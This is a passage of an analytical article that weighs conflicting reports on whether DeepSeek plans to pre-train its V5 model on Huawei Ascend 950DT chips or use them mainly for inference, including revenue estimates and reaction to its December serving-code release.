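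A complete reversal in two months is harder to believe, because DeepSeek must have started work on the tools well before September, and Liang was already telling investors that he wanted to train on Chinese chips. More likely, DeepSeek had been preparing for training all along and became more definite about V5 during the autumn.

The reports could also concern different chips, but this explanation is weak because Bloomberg named the 950DT and Caiwen named the 950 family, in which the 950DT is the chip Huawei intended for training. DeepSeek might reserve 950DTs with more memory or more cores for V5, but no source has described such a split.

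A better explanation is that the reports concern chips at different sites. Bloomberg reported what the chips at one data centre, in Ulanqab, were for, and most of that centre would open after the reported V5 date. DeepSeek could use 160,000 chips there for inference and train V5 on a much smaller cluster elsewhere. It was already serving customers on 950DTs by December 2026, before Ulanqab's new capacity was ready, so some of the chips had evidently gone to other sites.

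The sources also probably knew about different things, so each could have given a reporter an honest account even though the reports conflict. Someone involved in the data centre would know what DeepSeek had ordered and why, but might know nothing about V5. An investor would hear about Liang's ambitions but not about which cluster would run which job. A supplier might see preparations for a training cluster and assume that DeepSeek had committed its flagship model to it, when the company was only planning a trial.

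DeepSeek has good business reasons to use most of its 950DTs for inference. At the off-peak revenue of $17.60 per chip per hour that Chu reported, 8,192 chips used for inference would bring in about $173 million in the time a 50-day training run takes. This figure assumes DeepSeek has enough customers to keep the extra chips equally busy, so the real loss from training could be much smaller. But DeepSeek had been limiting its Pro service because it didn't have enough chips, so it would probably lose some business by training on 950DTs.

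Ascend also compares better with Nvidia in inference than in training. A company with both would normally train on its Nvidia chips and serve customers on Ascend, as Bloomberg described. If DeepSeek had the equivalent of 20,000 Hopper chips, as the unconfirmed transcript suggests, and ran them all as efficiently as it ran V3, it could repeat V4-Pro's pre-training in about 16 days. It wouldn't need Ascend to train a model of that size unless its Nvidia chips were busy with other work.

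DeepSeek has more reason to train on Huawei chips as its models grow. If each chip in the Inner Mongolia order is worth about half an H100, the order would add roughly four times the computing power DeepSeek reportedly had in May. If most of its future chips come from Huawei and it can't train on them, DeepSeek will have to train its largest models on a shrinking share of its hardware. This gives it a reason to accept a slower and riskier V5 run, and is consistent with Liang's reported description of training on Chinese chips as a priority.

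The reports most likely conflict because they describe different sites and rely on sources with partial knowledge. DeepSeek could have intended the Inner Mongolia chips for inference while preparing a separate Ascend cluster for V5. The claim that DeepSeek will pre-train V5 on Ascend has the weakest support, because it appears only in the November reports, which may share sources. The Information's account supports the broader claim that DeepSeek wants to train on Huawei chips, but does not specify V5 or pre-training.

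### After the November report

When DeepSeek later published its Ascend serving code, on December 1, it said its own operations had shown that Ascend could provide inference to the highest standards. According to Chu's account of the announcement, DeepSeek made no such claim about training.

Some of the reaction blurred the difference between training a model and running one. The service's code runs a finished model, but Huang Haifeng, a technology commentator in Beijing, told Chu that the service showed what "training Chinese models on Chinese chips" looked like in practice.

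English-language coverage up to early December contained no confirmation or denial of the V5 plan from either DeepSeek or Huawei.
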